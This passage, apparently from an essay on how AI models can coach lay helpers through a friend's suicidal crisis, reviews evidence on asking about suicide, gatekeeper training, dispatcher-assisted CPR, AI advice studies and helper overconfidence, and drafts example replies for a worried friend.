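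Later reviewers reached much the same conclusion. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies and found a very small fall in suicidal thoughts after people answered questions about suicide or saw other material about it (g = −0.13). *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 studies and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues used eight studies to compare research participants who were asked about suicide or self-harm with those who were not. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress, but said more trials with a low risk of bias are needed to settle the question.

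Mental Health First Aid International tells first aiders that the fear of putting the idea of suicide in someone's head is unfounded. This slightly overstates the evidence. A bigger problem is that the people who asked about suicide in these studies were mostly researchers and clinicians, often using a questionnaire, and none was a frightened friend on the phone.

It is hard to see why the same question would become dangerous when a friend asks it, though. In the 2025 survey, people whose helpers had asked about suicide were slightly more likely to say the support had improved their mental health (r = 0.17), which is somewhat reassuring. A model can therefore tell Maya with reasonable confidence that asking Daniel directly is very unlikely to make things worse.

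### Gatekeeper training

The gatekeeper course QPR usually takes an hour and a half to two hours, far less than an MHFA course. It reliably makes people better informed and more confident, but *Increasing Knowledge, Skills, and Confidence Concerning Students' Suicidality Through a Gatekeeper Workshop* notes that it does not always change what they do, such as whether they ask young people at risk about suicide.

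Austria's national programme had similar results. In *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program*, trainees asked about suicide in response to warning signs slightly more often after the course than before (d = 0.16). The share of suicidal people whom they referred appropriately rose from 56% to 68%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

The SEYLE trial (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe) tested whether gatekeeper training prevents suicide attempts. Researchers randomly assigned 168 schools in ten European Union countries, with 11,110 pupils, to one of four groups. In one group, teachers and other staff took QPR gatekeeper training; in another, pupils took part in a programme called Youth Aware of Mental Health; in a third, professionals screened pupils and referred those at risk; and the fourth was a control group. The analysis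 excluded pupils who had ever attempted suicide or had recently had severe suicidal thoughts, so it counted only new cases.

After three months, none of the programmes differed significantly from the control group. After 12 months, only the programme for pupils did. In those schools, 14 pupils (0.70%) had attempted suicide, compared with 34 (1.51%) in the control schools, an odds ratio of 0.45. New cases of severe suicidal thoughts also fell by about half. Training the teachers had no detectable effect on suicide attempts or severe suicidal thoughts.

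This is disappointing for gatekeeper training, but it is less relevant to Maya than it might seem. A teacher with QPR training has to notice one troubled pupil among many, and most of the pupils in the trial never attempted suicide. Maya has already noticed someone who needs help. The trial can't show whether asking the right person the right question does any good, because gatekeepers may have done so only rarely.

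### Moving dangerous things out of reach

The guidelines have an odd gap on means safety, which involves removing things that a suicidal person could use to harm themselves. Ross and colleagues gave their panels nine statements about it, and the panels endorsed none of them. The 2008 panels had not endorsed any such statements either. The researchers take this as a lack of agreement about when and how a first aider should remove these things.

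Public means safety measures, which make dangerous things harder to reach, have some of the best evidence in suicide prevention. But a friend who searches a suicidal man's flat could provoke a struggle, frighten him or get hurt. The panels may have had these risks in mind, although Ross and colleagues do not report the panels' reasons.

According to the guidelines, a first aider who learns that the person has the means to act should ring a crisis line or mental health service for advice, or the police if there is a weapon, and stay out of danger. They should also work with the person and not act alone. In keeping with that, if Daniel mentions something he might use, Maya could ask him to go to another room while they talk, or to let his brother take it away. A model can offer this as a sensible suggestion but can't claim the expert panels endorsed it.

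The panels also rejected all 13 statements about distracting the person until the urge passes. But the strangers Owens and colleagues interviewed often talked about everyday things, which seemed to help. If Daniel wants to talk about the dog for ten minutes, Maya should let him.

### What a model can pass on

Asking directly about suicide is the best-supported advice, because many studies have looked for harm from it and found none. Almost all the other suicide advice rests on expert agreement, including the advice to listen without arguing, avoid using guilt, stay with the person, make a safety plan and refuse to keep a secret. The 2025 survey gives some support to the recommended actions as a group, but little to any one of them.

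Expert agreement is still useful, especially when half of the experts have been suicidal themselves. A model should pass the advice on, because Maya has to say something and would otherwise improvise. But it should not tell her that research has proved that the advice works, or treat it as a disaster if she departs from it.

The effect of cutting 12 hours of teaching to a few lines on a phone is less clear. Mental Health First Aid Australia's web page *How to talk about suicide* already gives the approach and the question in a few short bullet points. The organisation also publishes the written guidelines free of charge, and its *MHFA Guidelines* summarises a study of people who had downloaded them. Those who used them reported more empathic and more successful helping two months later. But people who download guidelines and fill in two questionnaires about them are probably keen helpers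 anyway.

The trials in the 2018 meta-analysis that compared the course with other mental health education generally found no significant difference. In one of them, the other group received only the MHFA manual and four weekly emails reminding them to read it. So people may be able to get much of the knowledge from reading.

Six lines of text probably can't give a helper everything a course does. Trainees on a course have time to ask questions, hear how other people would put things, and get used to saying the word "suicide" aloud. They also learn what to do about a range of problems, so they can adapt if the person turns out to be drunk or hearing voices. Ross and colleagues worried that their guidelines, with 164 actions, might be too complicated for some first aiders. The model has to choose what to include, and for someone in Maya's position the question about suicide should come before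 nearly everything else.

The advantage of a model over a course is that Maya would get the advice a few minutes before she uses it, and could ask for more if Daniel says something she did not expect. Trainees' knowledge fades over the months after a course, and many will not need it until long after that.

### If Daniel answers

Maya should start with why she is ringing, then ask about suicide. She could say, "You asked me to look after the dog and then you stopped answering, and I'm worried. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The model can warn her that this will feel blunt, and add that asking is very unlikely to put the idea in his head.

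If he says yes, she needs to know whether he has already done anything to hurt himself. If he has, he needs an ambulance. If he hasn't, she can thank him for telling her and ask whether he has a plan, whether he has been drinking, and whether anyone is with him. After that she should mostly listen. She doesn't have to find him a new job tonight or persuade him that life is worth living.

The advice not to leave him alone is the hardest for her to follow, because she is half an hour away. She can stay on the phone, ask who could be with him sooner, and offer to get his brother or a crisis line involved. If he asks her to promise not to tell anyone, she should refuse kindly, explain why, and tell him who she will contact. He may be angry with her. Mental Health First Aid International tells first aiders to expect this and not to take it personally.

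If he says no and sounds puzzled, she can tell him that she is relieved and that the text scared her. She should still ask what he meant by it and how he has been since he lost his job, because people don't always admit to suicidal thoughts the first time someone asks.

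## Coaching someone through an intervention

Coaching is advice tailored to what the helper is about to do. If Maya asks about Daniel, the model refers her when it gives her the number of a crisis line, informs her when it lists the warning signs of suicide, and coaches her when it tells her to ring him now and gives her a first sentence to say if he picks up. A good reply may do all three, but only coaching depends on where she is, what she has tried and what she plans to do next.

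An adviser can coach live, as an emergency dispatcher does when telling a caller where to put their hands. A model can also help with the wording beforehand, for example by drafting the text Maya will send. Or the helper can rehearse the conversation with a simulated person. Maya has no time for that, but the student with the paranoid flatmate might, if the flatmate is calm and the conversation can wait until tomorrow.

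### The argument for coaching

The argument that a model should coach helpers, and not only refer them, rests on four claims:

1. The helper is going to act whatever the model says.
2. She can reach the absent person sooner than a professional can.
3. Brief advice improves what she does.
4. A model can give that advice reliably.

If all four are true, a model that withholds advice does not keep amateurs out of the crisis. It only leaves them less prepared.

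But some people who ask have not decided to act, and advice can lead them to do so. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian study of how dispatchers introduced CPR to callers. When the dispatcher said "we're going to" or "you will", 97% of callers agreed to do it, compared with 84% for "you need to" and 43% for "do you want to" or "would you like to". Dispatchers may have chosen the softer words for callers who already sounded reluctant, so the wording probably does not explain the whole gap. Even so, an adviser seems to influence whether people act as well as how they do it. This matters a great deal for the man in the flat, because a reply about how to knock on his neighbours' door could lead him to go there, but it hardly matters when the action is ringing Daniel,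 which is nearly harmless.

Sometimes another person can reach someone in crisis faster than the helper can. In some of the studies that Imbriaco and colleagues reviewed, up to 48% of callers were not with the patient, so the dispatcher had nobody to coach. Maya can at least talk to Daniel from a distance, but if he doesn't answer, an ambulance crew may well reach him before she does. She would then do better to call an ambulance than to get advice about her visit.

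The claim that brief advice helps is easier to defend for CPR, which has a correct technique, than for a conversation about suicide. Researchers have not yet shown that even a 12-hour course for helpers benefits the person they help. A model can also do very well in tests and still fail when a frightened person is typing in a hurry.

### The case for referral alone

A company could reasonably decide that its model should give Maya a crisis line's number and leave the rest to the counsellor. The counsellor can question Maya, hear how she sounds and, as in the calls that Gould and colleagues studied, bring in an outreach team or the emergency services. A phone number is hard to get wrong, whereas anything more the model writes could contain a mistake or delay her call.

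Many people don't call crisis lines. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that the lines reduce the immediate risk for people who call, but that few people call when they are shown the number without any context. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will, and others don't know that the lines exist. This evidence concerns people who are themselves in crisis. A worried friend has less to fear from calling, but she may not realise that the line is for her too.

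Transferring someone to another helper also takes time. In one study in the review by Imbriaco and colleagues, transferring callers to a physician for CPR instructions delayed the first chest compression by a median of 231.5 seconds, nearly four minutes. A trained dispatcher could have given the same instructions immediately. Maya gains more from a transfer than those callers did, because a counsellor can do things that a model cannot, but she may still need something to do while she waits.

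A model can combine coaching with referral by coaching someone through the call. It can tell Maya whom to ring, that they take calls from friends, and what to say first. This is better than giving her only a phone number if it makes her more likely to call, but worse if it keeps her in the chat when she should be on the phone. A trial could test this by comparing how many helpers call after each kind of reply. Until someone runs one, the sensible compromise is to coach briefly and put the call near the top of the reply.

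### How dispatchers coach CPR

Saltz and Leibowicz mention that people sometimes call QPR, the gatekeeper method, the CPR of suicide emergencies. CPR itself is the best-studied case of live coaching. After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by 7–10% with each minute without CPR or a defibrillator, so dispatchers talk callers through CPR while the ambulance is on its way.

In the simplest protocols, the dispatcher establishes only whether the person is conscious and whether they are breathing normally. If they are neither, the dispatcher immediately tells the caller to start chest compressions. Imbriaco and colleagues reviewed 58 studies from real emergencies and found that compressions started sooner when protocols had fewer questions. More callers did CPR when dispatchers left out the rescue breaths and the old instruction to look, listen and feel for breathing.

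Once the caller has started CPR, the dispatcher gives short commands such as "push hard" and "don't stop", sets the rhythm, and says that the ambulance is coming. The dispatcher stays on the line to correct the caller's technique. Moving a patient into position can take 90 seconds, so some researchers recommend starting CPR with the patient as they are if the caller can't move them quickly.

Many callers hesitate, which the British call-handlers in *All sorts of colours of emotions* mostly blamed on strong emotions, physical difficulties, doubt about whether the patient needed CPR, and fear of doing harm. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, ambulance call-takers describe reassuring people by promising to stay with them and tell them what to do. They also noticed that having a task gave callers something to focus on besides their panic.

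Callers can be wrong about the patient too. In about a fifth of cardiac arrest calls in one Australian study, the caller said the patient was already dead. These callers refused CPR far more often than other callers (38% against 10%), yet 15% of the patients they said were dead regained a heartbeat. A dispatcher therefore has to take the caller's distress seriously without accepting their conclusion, and so does a model when a helper says that it is too late or that nothing is wrong.

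### Does the coaching save lives?

Callers usually do what dispatchers ask. *Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival* (Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues, 2021) reports that instructions led to CPR a median of 70% of the time across the five studies that measured this. It also compares how many patients survived with good brain function. The table's two columns don't match because their medians come from different studies, four at discharge and three at one month.

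| CPR before the ambulance arrived | Survived well, at hospital discharge | Survived well, at one month |
|---|---|---|
| Coached by a dispatcher | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Started by a bystander without coaching | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| None | 4.4% | 2.5% |

Patients do better with coached CPR than with none, but the groups compared already differed. People who start CPR unprompted have often had training and probably start earlier. People who refuse to give CPR may do so because the patient looks dead, which would make coaching seem more effective than it is.

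*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Dispatcher-Assisted CPR* (Nikolaou, Dainty and colleagues, 2019) found no randomised trials comparing coaching with no coaching. It included 33 observational studies with 544,037 cases. After adjustment for differences between patients, dispatcher coaching was associated with better odds of surviving to hospital discharge (odds ratio 1.33, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.66), but that figure comes from only one study. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

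The international body that writes resuscitation guidance strongly recommends that dispatchers give CPR instructions. Bray, Smyth and colleagues (2025) repeat the recommendation in *Adult Basic Life Support*, but they acknowledge that the evidence is weak, and they found too little to endorse any particular way of improving the instructions. The recommendation still seems right, since bystander CPR greatly improves survival and, without coaching, callers often do nothing.

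The dispatch research is useful as evidence of how frightened people follow instructions, but its figures shouldn't be treated as evidence for coaching Maya. Chest compressions are much the same for every adult, and the patient can't argue, but Daniel can hang up, lie, or ask Maya who told her to say that.

### What an overloaded helper can take in

*Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026) compared two dispatch scripts with 42 Thai students who had never learned CPR. Each student took part in a simulated emergency call with a manikin. Half heard the 21-step national script, and half heard a shorter one with 16 steps. The shorter script had one action in each prompt, stressed the important words, and added a little encouragement.

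With the short script, 90.5% of students recognised the cardiac arrest within a minute, compared with 47.6% of the others. The short-script group also found the instructions easier to follow, rating the effort at a median of 4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6. They started compressions after a median of 188 seconds instead of 260, but there were so few students that the difference could have been due to chance. Some of the time saved may have come from not confirming the address, a step a real dispatcher can't always skip.

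None of the 42 students pressed hard enough, whichever script they heard. Clear instructions helped them start the right action sooner but didn't make them good at it. Most also stopped compressions whenever the dispatcher paused. Maya will face a worse version of this problem, because once Daniel picks up she will be listening to him and not reading a chat. So she needs to know before she dials how she will start and what she will do if he doesn't answer.

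### AI systems as first aid instructors

Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* reports that when researchers asked voice assistants for CPR directions in 2023, the directions were so poor that the team recommended calling emergency services instead. Those assistants belong to an earlier generation of software.

Today's models give much better CPR instructions. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a 2026 study that scored six families of models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, against a checklist. The simulated emergencies ranged from drownings to a collapse while jogging, with patients from toddlers to the elderly. On average, the models covered 90% of the basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, but only 70% of the finer points,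 such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

The researchers then built a specialised system, ChatCPR, from dispatchers' training materials and corrected it wherever it failed. They compared its instructions with those dispatchers gave in recordings of 12 real emergency calls. ChatCPR covered 100% of the basic steps and 99% of the advanced ones, while the dispatchers covered 85% and 63%.

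This is an impressive result for the instructions, but nobody was trying to perform CPR by following them. The dispatchers were working live with callers who may have been crying or shouting, and they may not have had time for some of the steps they missed. Completeness also raises the score on a checklist, but a caller can only do one thing at a time. The researchers say ChatCPR still needs testing in chaotic settings to see how easily people can follow it.

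### When a person comes between the model and the answer

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested what happens when ordinary people use a capable model. The study gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

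Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Participants left out details that the models needed, often because they didn't know which details mattered. The models offered several possibilities, some right and some wrong, and participants could not always tell which to trust. Even when a model named the right condition, the participant could leave it out of the final answer. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, but the simulations did not predict how real people would fare.

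The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But better medical knowledge alone would not have fixed the problem, because the models already had most of the knowledge they needed. A helper like Maya is in a harder position than the study's participants, who had a complete written description and nothing at stake. She has one text message, and she has to act on the reply with someone who may not cooperate.

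### Help with the wording

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that AI can improve what people say to someone in distress. The 300 participants were volunteers from TalkLife, a website where people support one another with mental health problems. They all had a short lesson on empathy and then wrote replies to ten real posts. A random half could ask HAILEY, an AI system, for suggestions.

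HAILEY proposed changes to the volunteer's draft, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", and the volunteer could accept a change, rewrite it or ignore it. Other TalkLife users then compared replies written with and without HAILEY. They preferred the reply written with it 47% of the time and the one written without it 37% of the time, and rated the rest equal. Software that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77, which was 19.6% higher than the 1.48 average for the others.

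Volunteers who said they found it hard to write supportive replies gained about 39% on the software's score, compared with 12% for the others. A helper who doesn't know what to say may benefit more than the overall averages suggest, though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

The gain was still small, since both groups scored under 2 out of 6. The people who had written the posts never saw the replies, so the trial measured how empathic the replies looked, not whether they comforted anyone. The researchers also removed every post about suicide or self-harm. HAILEY is a fair model for helping Maya with a text message, which she can edit before sending, but a much weaker one for a phone call, where she has no draft.

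### Practising with a simulated person

Rehearsal may suit the phone call better. Kognito, an American training company, makes simulations in which the trainee chooses what to say to a virtual person in distress. ReflexAI's HomeTeam lets military veterans practise supporting a simulated fellow veteran. A general chatbot can also play the friend if the user asks it to.

Like a course, this kind of practice gets people used to saying the word "suicide", and it also lets them retry a sentence that comes out badly. But it is hard to tell whether they have improved. Sensors in the Thai study's manikin showed that every student pressed too lightly, but no sensor can show whether a sentence that worked on a simulated friend would work on the real one. If simulated friends are more forgiving than real people, trainees may overestimate their skill.

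Rehearsal is therefore most useful for people who expect to need it, such as teachers or the relatives of someone who has been suicidal before. If Maya asks to practise at 23:40, the model should tell her to ring Daniel first.

### Writing a first reply

The model should put the most urgent step first, because a frightened reader may act on the first instruction she sees and not read the rest. It should word that step as a direct instruction. The dispatch research suggests that "ring him now" will get more people to the phone than "you may want to consider reaching out". Because firm wording is persuasive, the model should use it only for steps that are safe to take, like making a call, and not to send anyone into a place that may be dangerous.

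The AI should give only a few steps, with one action in each. The Thai students found such instructions easier to follow, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study struggled to pick the right answer out of several. Anything Maya doesn't need in the next ten minutes can wait for a later message.

If she asks what to say, the model should give her exact words. Advice like "Express concern in a non-judgemental way" leaves her to find the words herself, which is the hard part. Most volunteers who used HAILEY's suggestions inserted them directly, which suggests that people in this position want wording they can use as is. But the strangers Owens and colleagues interviewed did well without a script, so the model should also tell her that she can use her own words.

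Here is a reply that breaks most of these rules:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. You clearly care about Daniel. Messages like this can be worrying, especially after a job loss, although there may be an innocent explanation. Warning signs of suicide include hopelessness, withdrawal, changes in sleep and heavier drinking. You could call or text him, contact his family, ask a neighbour to knock, visit him, request a welfare check or speak to a crisis line. If you reach him, listen without judging or blaming him, ask open questions and encourage him to seek professional help. If you believe he is in immediate danger, contact the emergency services. Remember to look after yourself too. Has he ever talked about suicide? Does he live alone?

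Almost everything in the AI's reply is sound, and it would probably do well on a checklist. But it gives Maya six ways of contacting someone without suggesting which to try first. It doesn't mention the emergency services until the seventh sentence, and then only as an option if she believes Daniel is in immediate danger, which is what she can't work out. It then asks her two questions, so she may stay to type the answers.

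A more usable reply would be:

> Ring Daniel now. If he answers, you could say, "Your text scared me. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Then listen, and stay on the line. If he doesn't pick up, ring the emergency number and ask for an ambulance. Read them his text and give them his address. I can't contact anyone for you. Tell me what happens as soon as you can.

This version leaves out a lot, including his brother, the warning signs and any sympathy for Maya, all of which can go in the next message. It also tells her to call for help on fairly weak evidence, and Daniel may just be asleep. If she objects that he never wanted the police involved, the model can discuss that with her after she has tried his phone.

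The model still has to check what she understood. If she writes back "no answer, getting in the car", she may have called an ambulance, or she may have skipped that step because driving over feels more like helping. Before advising her about the visit, the model should ask whether she has called the emergency number and, if she hasn't, tell her to do so before she sets off.

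## Confidence and competence in the helper

A helper who has just read clear instructions may feel ready to carry them out. Psychologists call this feeling self-efficacy, Albert Bandura's term for a person's judgement of how well they can do what a situation requires. It differs from competence, which is doing it well. Maya has self-efficacy if she believes she can ask Daniel about suicide, but she would show competence by asking him directly and then listening to the answer.

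Researchers who study gatekeepers sometimes don't separate confidence from competence. *Gatekeeper Training and Minimum Standards of Competency* and *Gatekeeper competencies for suicide prevention among Korean social work students* both count self-efficacy as one of the competencies a gatekeeper needs. This makes some sense, because someone who doubts that she can ask about suicide probably won't ask. But it also means that a course that only raises confidence can seem to have raised competence.

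### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers were using one word for three different mistakes.

- Overestimation is thinking you did, or will do, better than you really do. A student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking you are better than other people. Maya would be overplacing herself if she assumed she could handle the call better than a crisis counsellor.
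- Overprecision is being too sure that a judgement is correct. Maya might be 95% sure that Daniel is only drunk, when people who feel that sure on so little evidence are often wrong.

Overprecision is the most persistent kind of overconfidence. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the right answer. The ranges contained it less than half the time.

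Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. After a hard task, people usually overestimate how well they did but think they did worse than others. After an easy one, they underestimate how well they did but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. The less a person knows, the closer her guess stays to what she expected beforehand. In their model, her estimate of her own score is α*m* + (1 − α)*y*, where *m* is the score she expected, *y* is her impression of how it went, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the impression becomes less reliable.

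A conversation about suicide is difficult, and so is judging how well it went. If the theory applies to conversations as well as quizzes, Maya will judge her call with Daniel largely by how she expected it to go. A model that spends ten minutes telling her she is doing brilliantly would raise that expectation without improving the call.

### Too little confidence and too much

Lack of confidence seems to stop people helping. In *An Online-Based Survey to Assess Knowledge, Attitudes, and Barriers*, which covered first aid after road accidents, 732 Jordanian adults most often named lack of training (77%), lack of knowledge (76%) and fear (58%) as barriers. *Practice and Perception of First Aid Among Lay First Responders* found that 37% of its participants in southern India had held back from helping in an emergency once in the past six months, and another 35% had done so more than once. Common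 reasons were not knowing what to do, fear of the scene and fear of legal trouble.

*A nationwide survey of first aid training and encounters in Norway* found that 89% of respondents who had met a situation that needed first aid said they had given it, although respondents knew less than their training would suggest. The 89% figure may be too high, because people may forget the times they walked past.

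Too much confidence causes different problems. The student might decide that his flatmate has schizophrenia and start treating everything the flatmate says as a symptom. The man in the flat might knock on his neighbour's door because he trusts himself to calm him down. Maya might keep Daniel talking until three in the morning and tell nobody.

A model should make helpers more confident about safe steps, like calling someone, and less confident about diagnosing, going into danger or managing alone. It shouldn't try to raise or lower their confidence in general, because overconfidence is much more dangerous when the next step is knocking on the neighbours' door than when it is ringing Daniel.

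### How closely confidence follows skill

CPR is the easiest skill for comparing confidence with competence, because technique can be tested on a manikin. In *Relationship between level of CPR training, self-reported skills, and actual manikin test*, Lund-Kordahl, Mathiassen and colleagues (2019) tested 237 Norwegian soldiers. Some had taken a basic first aid course with five hours of CPR, some a longer course with 18 hours, and some the longer course plus other courses.

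| Training | "Well trained in CPR" (self-rating, of 10) | Effective rescue breaths | Correct compression depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.8 | 16% | 41% |
| Advanced | 7.9 | 56% | 71% |
| Advanced plus other courses | 8.8 | 86% | 82% |

Soldiers who rated themselves higher generally did better, and in that sense Lund-Kordahl and colleagues are right to conclude that the soldiers had good insight into their skills. But the basic group rated itself nearly seven out of ten while getting most of its rescue breaths wrong. A self-rating like this can help show which of two people is more skilled, but not whether either is good enough.

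*Initial implementation of the resuscitation quality improvement program in emergency department* found that, among trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital, confidence after a course was not significantly related to CPR scores. Nearly all of the trainees rated themselves highly, so there was little variation in confidence to correlate with the scores.

Members of the public can be confident but wrong. In interviews for *Needed but lacked*, a study of access to CPR training in China, a primary school teacher said that you press the chest about 30 times a minute. The correct rate is 100 to 120.

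Observers can misjudge performance too. *Importance of Immediate Electronic-Based Feedback to Enhance Feedback for First-Time CPR Trainees* describes an earlier study in which certified instructors passed 90% of medical students on a CPR test, but only 2% passed according to the manikin's measurements. If experts can miss that much in a physical skill, we can hardly expect Maya to know how well she is handling Daniel.

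Researchers can't test suicide conversations on a manikin, so they mostly use questionnaires. Chakouch, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program*, randomly assigned 524 Australian adults to one of two online gatekeeper courses lasting 60 to 90 minutes. On a scale from 6 to 30, average confidence rose from about 20.5 to about 25. Knowledge of how to respond to a suicidal person, scored out of ten, rose from 7.8 to 8.5 on one course and 8.1 on the other. Relative to the spread of starting scores, confidence rose by about one standard deviation, and knowledge by 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. Participants felt much more capable after learning only a little more about what to say, though their knowledge started high and had less room to grow. Nobody watched them talk to anyone.

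A French trial had similar results. In *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Virtual Simulation to Train Nursing Students*, Roux, Okuya and colleagues (2025) studied 68 students, some of whom did a simulated interview with a suicidal patient and received feedback, on top of their usual teaching. Their confidence rose significantly more than the other students' (p = 0.006). Their ability to pick appropriate responses also seemed to improve more, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). The trial was too small to rule out a real gain in skill, and results from student nurses apply only roughly to worried friends.

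### What AI help does to self-judgement

Someone who does a task with an AI has to judge the joint result. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this, using 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. In the second experiment, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised everyone extra money for accurately estimating their own score. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

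| | Average score (of 20) | Average guess | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 86 | 83 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 78 | 73 |

These numbers don't fully support the headline of Aalto University's October 2025 announcement of the published version, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The AI group scored higher and expected to score higher, but both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points.

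The last column is more worrying for a helper, because people using ChatGPT were ten points more confident in their wrong answers than people working alone, and almost as confident in them as in their right answers. In the first experiment, where all 246 people used ChatGPT, 59% said they relied on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Those who knew more about how AI works were slightly worse at judging their own scores. ChatGPT alone averaged under 14 on these questions, and today's models would do much better, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

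A newer study, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), is more reassuring. It asked 704 people, some of whom had used an AI assistant, to predict their scores on a six-question final test. Every group guessed too low, by half a question to one question on average, and the groups did not differ significantly. People may have guessed low because this test was easier than the law school questions, since Moore and Healy would expect people to underestimate themselves on an easy test. Together, the two studies give no good reason to think that AI always inflates people's opinion of themselves. But neither resembles a crisis, where Maya would do the hard part away from the screen.

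The helper also has to judge the AI's advice. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) showed people medical answers without revealing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. Participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were willing to act on them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared three models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The models' confidence better predicted whether an answer was right. The gap narrowed substantially when the researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

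A model can tell Maya firmly that asking about suicide is very unlikely to do harm, and say just as plainly that it can't judge from one text how much danger Daniel is in. If it sounded equally sure about the effect of asking and the level of danger, she wouldn't know which claim to rely on.

### Practice without feedback

The closest evidence on AI and difficult conversations comes from people training to be counsellors. For *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), Louie, Shah and colleagues recruited 94 novices in the United States and Britain, most of them with some education in psychology, social work or nursing. Each had a 10-minute text chat with a simulated patient, a 20-minute practice session with another, and a final 10-minute chat with a third. During the practice session, a randomly selected half could also read AI feedback on their replies and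 suggestions for improving them.

Among the people who practised without feedback, the share of replies that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points between the first chat and the last, while their confidence in skills such as listening and asking open questions went up. They underrated themselves on those skills at the start and overrated themselves by the end. In the feedback group, the share of strongly empathetic replies rose by 5.4 points. That rise could have been chance, but the difference between the groups was large (d = 0.72). The feedback group also got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said.

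Louie and colleagues suggest that people learned the wrong lesson from the simulated patients. The patients reacted sceptically to suggestions, so both groups learned to make fewer bad ones. But the patients responded to cold and warm replies in much the same way, so people without feedback had no reason to stay warm. Many of those people kept looking for solutions, and some kept rephrasing the same one to win the patient over. One explained, "I do not want to leave them with nothing, and nowhere to go," a feeling that a frightened friend could easily share.

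Feedback improved what people did, but it did not make them significantly better at judging themselves. Software scored the replies with only moderate accuracy, and the scenarios left out suicide. Every participant practised with an AI, so the study can't show how either group would compare with people who had no practice.

### Keeping confidence in proportion

A model could tell the helper what isn't her job, as MHFA courses already do when they teach that first aiders don't diagnose or treat. Maya doesn't have to work out whether Daniel is depressed or keep him safe by herself until morning. The tasks that remain are ones she can confirm she has done, such as ringing his brother, whereas she can't know whether she has "talked him down".

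The AI could also ask the helper to repeat the plan in her own words, as nurses sometimes ask patients to do with instructions. "What will you do if he doesn't pick up?" is a better question than "Do you understand?", which nearly everyone answers with yes. A wrong answer shows which step she has missed. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study sometimes left out the right condition even after the model had named it, and a check like this might have caught some of those mistakes.

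Stop conditions are events that end the helper's attempt to manage alone. She should choose them before she dials, because she will find it hard to judge how the call is going once she is on it. They should also be things she can observe, such as "if he hangs up" or "if he says he has hurt himself", rather than "if it stops going well", which depends on the judgement that people get wrong.

None of the trials described above tested these three steps, so the case for them is mostly common sense. Each takes only a sentence or two, so they are worth using even before anyone has tested how well they work.

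Feedback after practice is better supported, but it has to address specific things the person did. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback meant to improve people's awareness of their own thinking did not significantly change how well they predicted their scores. The gains can also fade. In a study described in *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours*, adding rehearsal to QPR improved people's general communication but not their suicide-related skills, and their scores had dropped three months later.

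### Could warnings put people off?

Someone who already doubts herself may read "you are not a professional" and do nothing. The Jordanian and Indian surveys suggest that many people are close to that point. People also tend to think others would do a hard task better, so a warning may confirm Maya's suspicion that someone more capable should deal with this. Daniel is better off if a friend calls him, even if that friend is overconfident.

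This is a good objection to general disclaimers, but a weaker one to limits on particular steps, especially if the model gives the action first. "Ring him now. You don't have to fix this, and you don't have to do it alone" limits Maya's role and makes the call less daunting. "I'm not a crisis service and you aren't trained for this, so please be careful" also sets a limit, but gives her nothing to do. For the man in the flat, a warning that stops him from knocking is a success, provided he phones for help instead.

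Making people feel more capable may not be enough to get them to act. *Suicide prevention training for allied health professionals within healthcare environments* mentions a study in which health workers felt more capable after training, but their reluctance to intervene did not fall significantly. A hesitant helper may need a specific next step more than encouragement.

### "No need to involve anyone"

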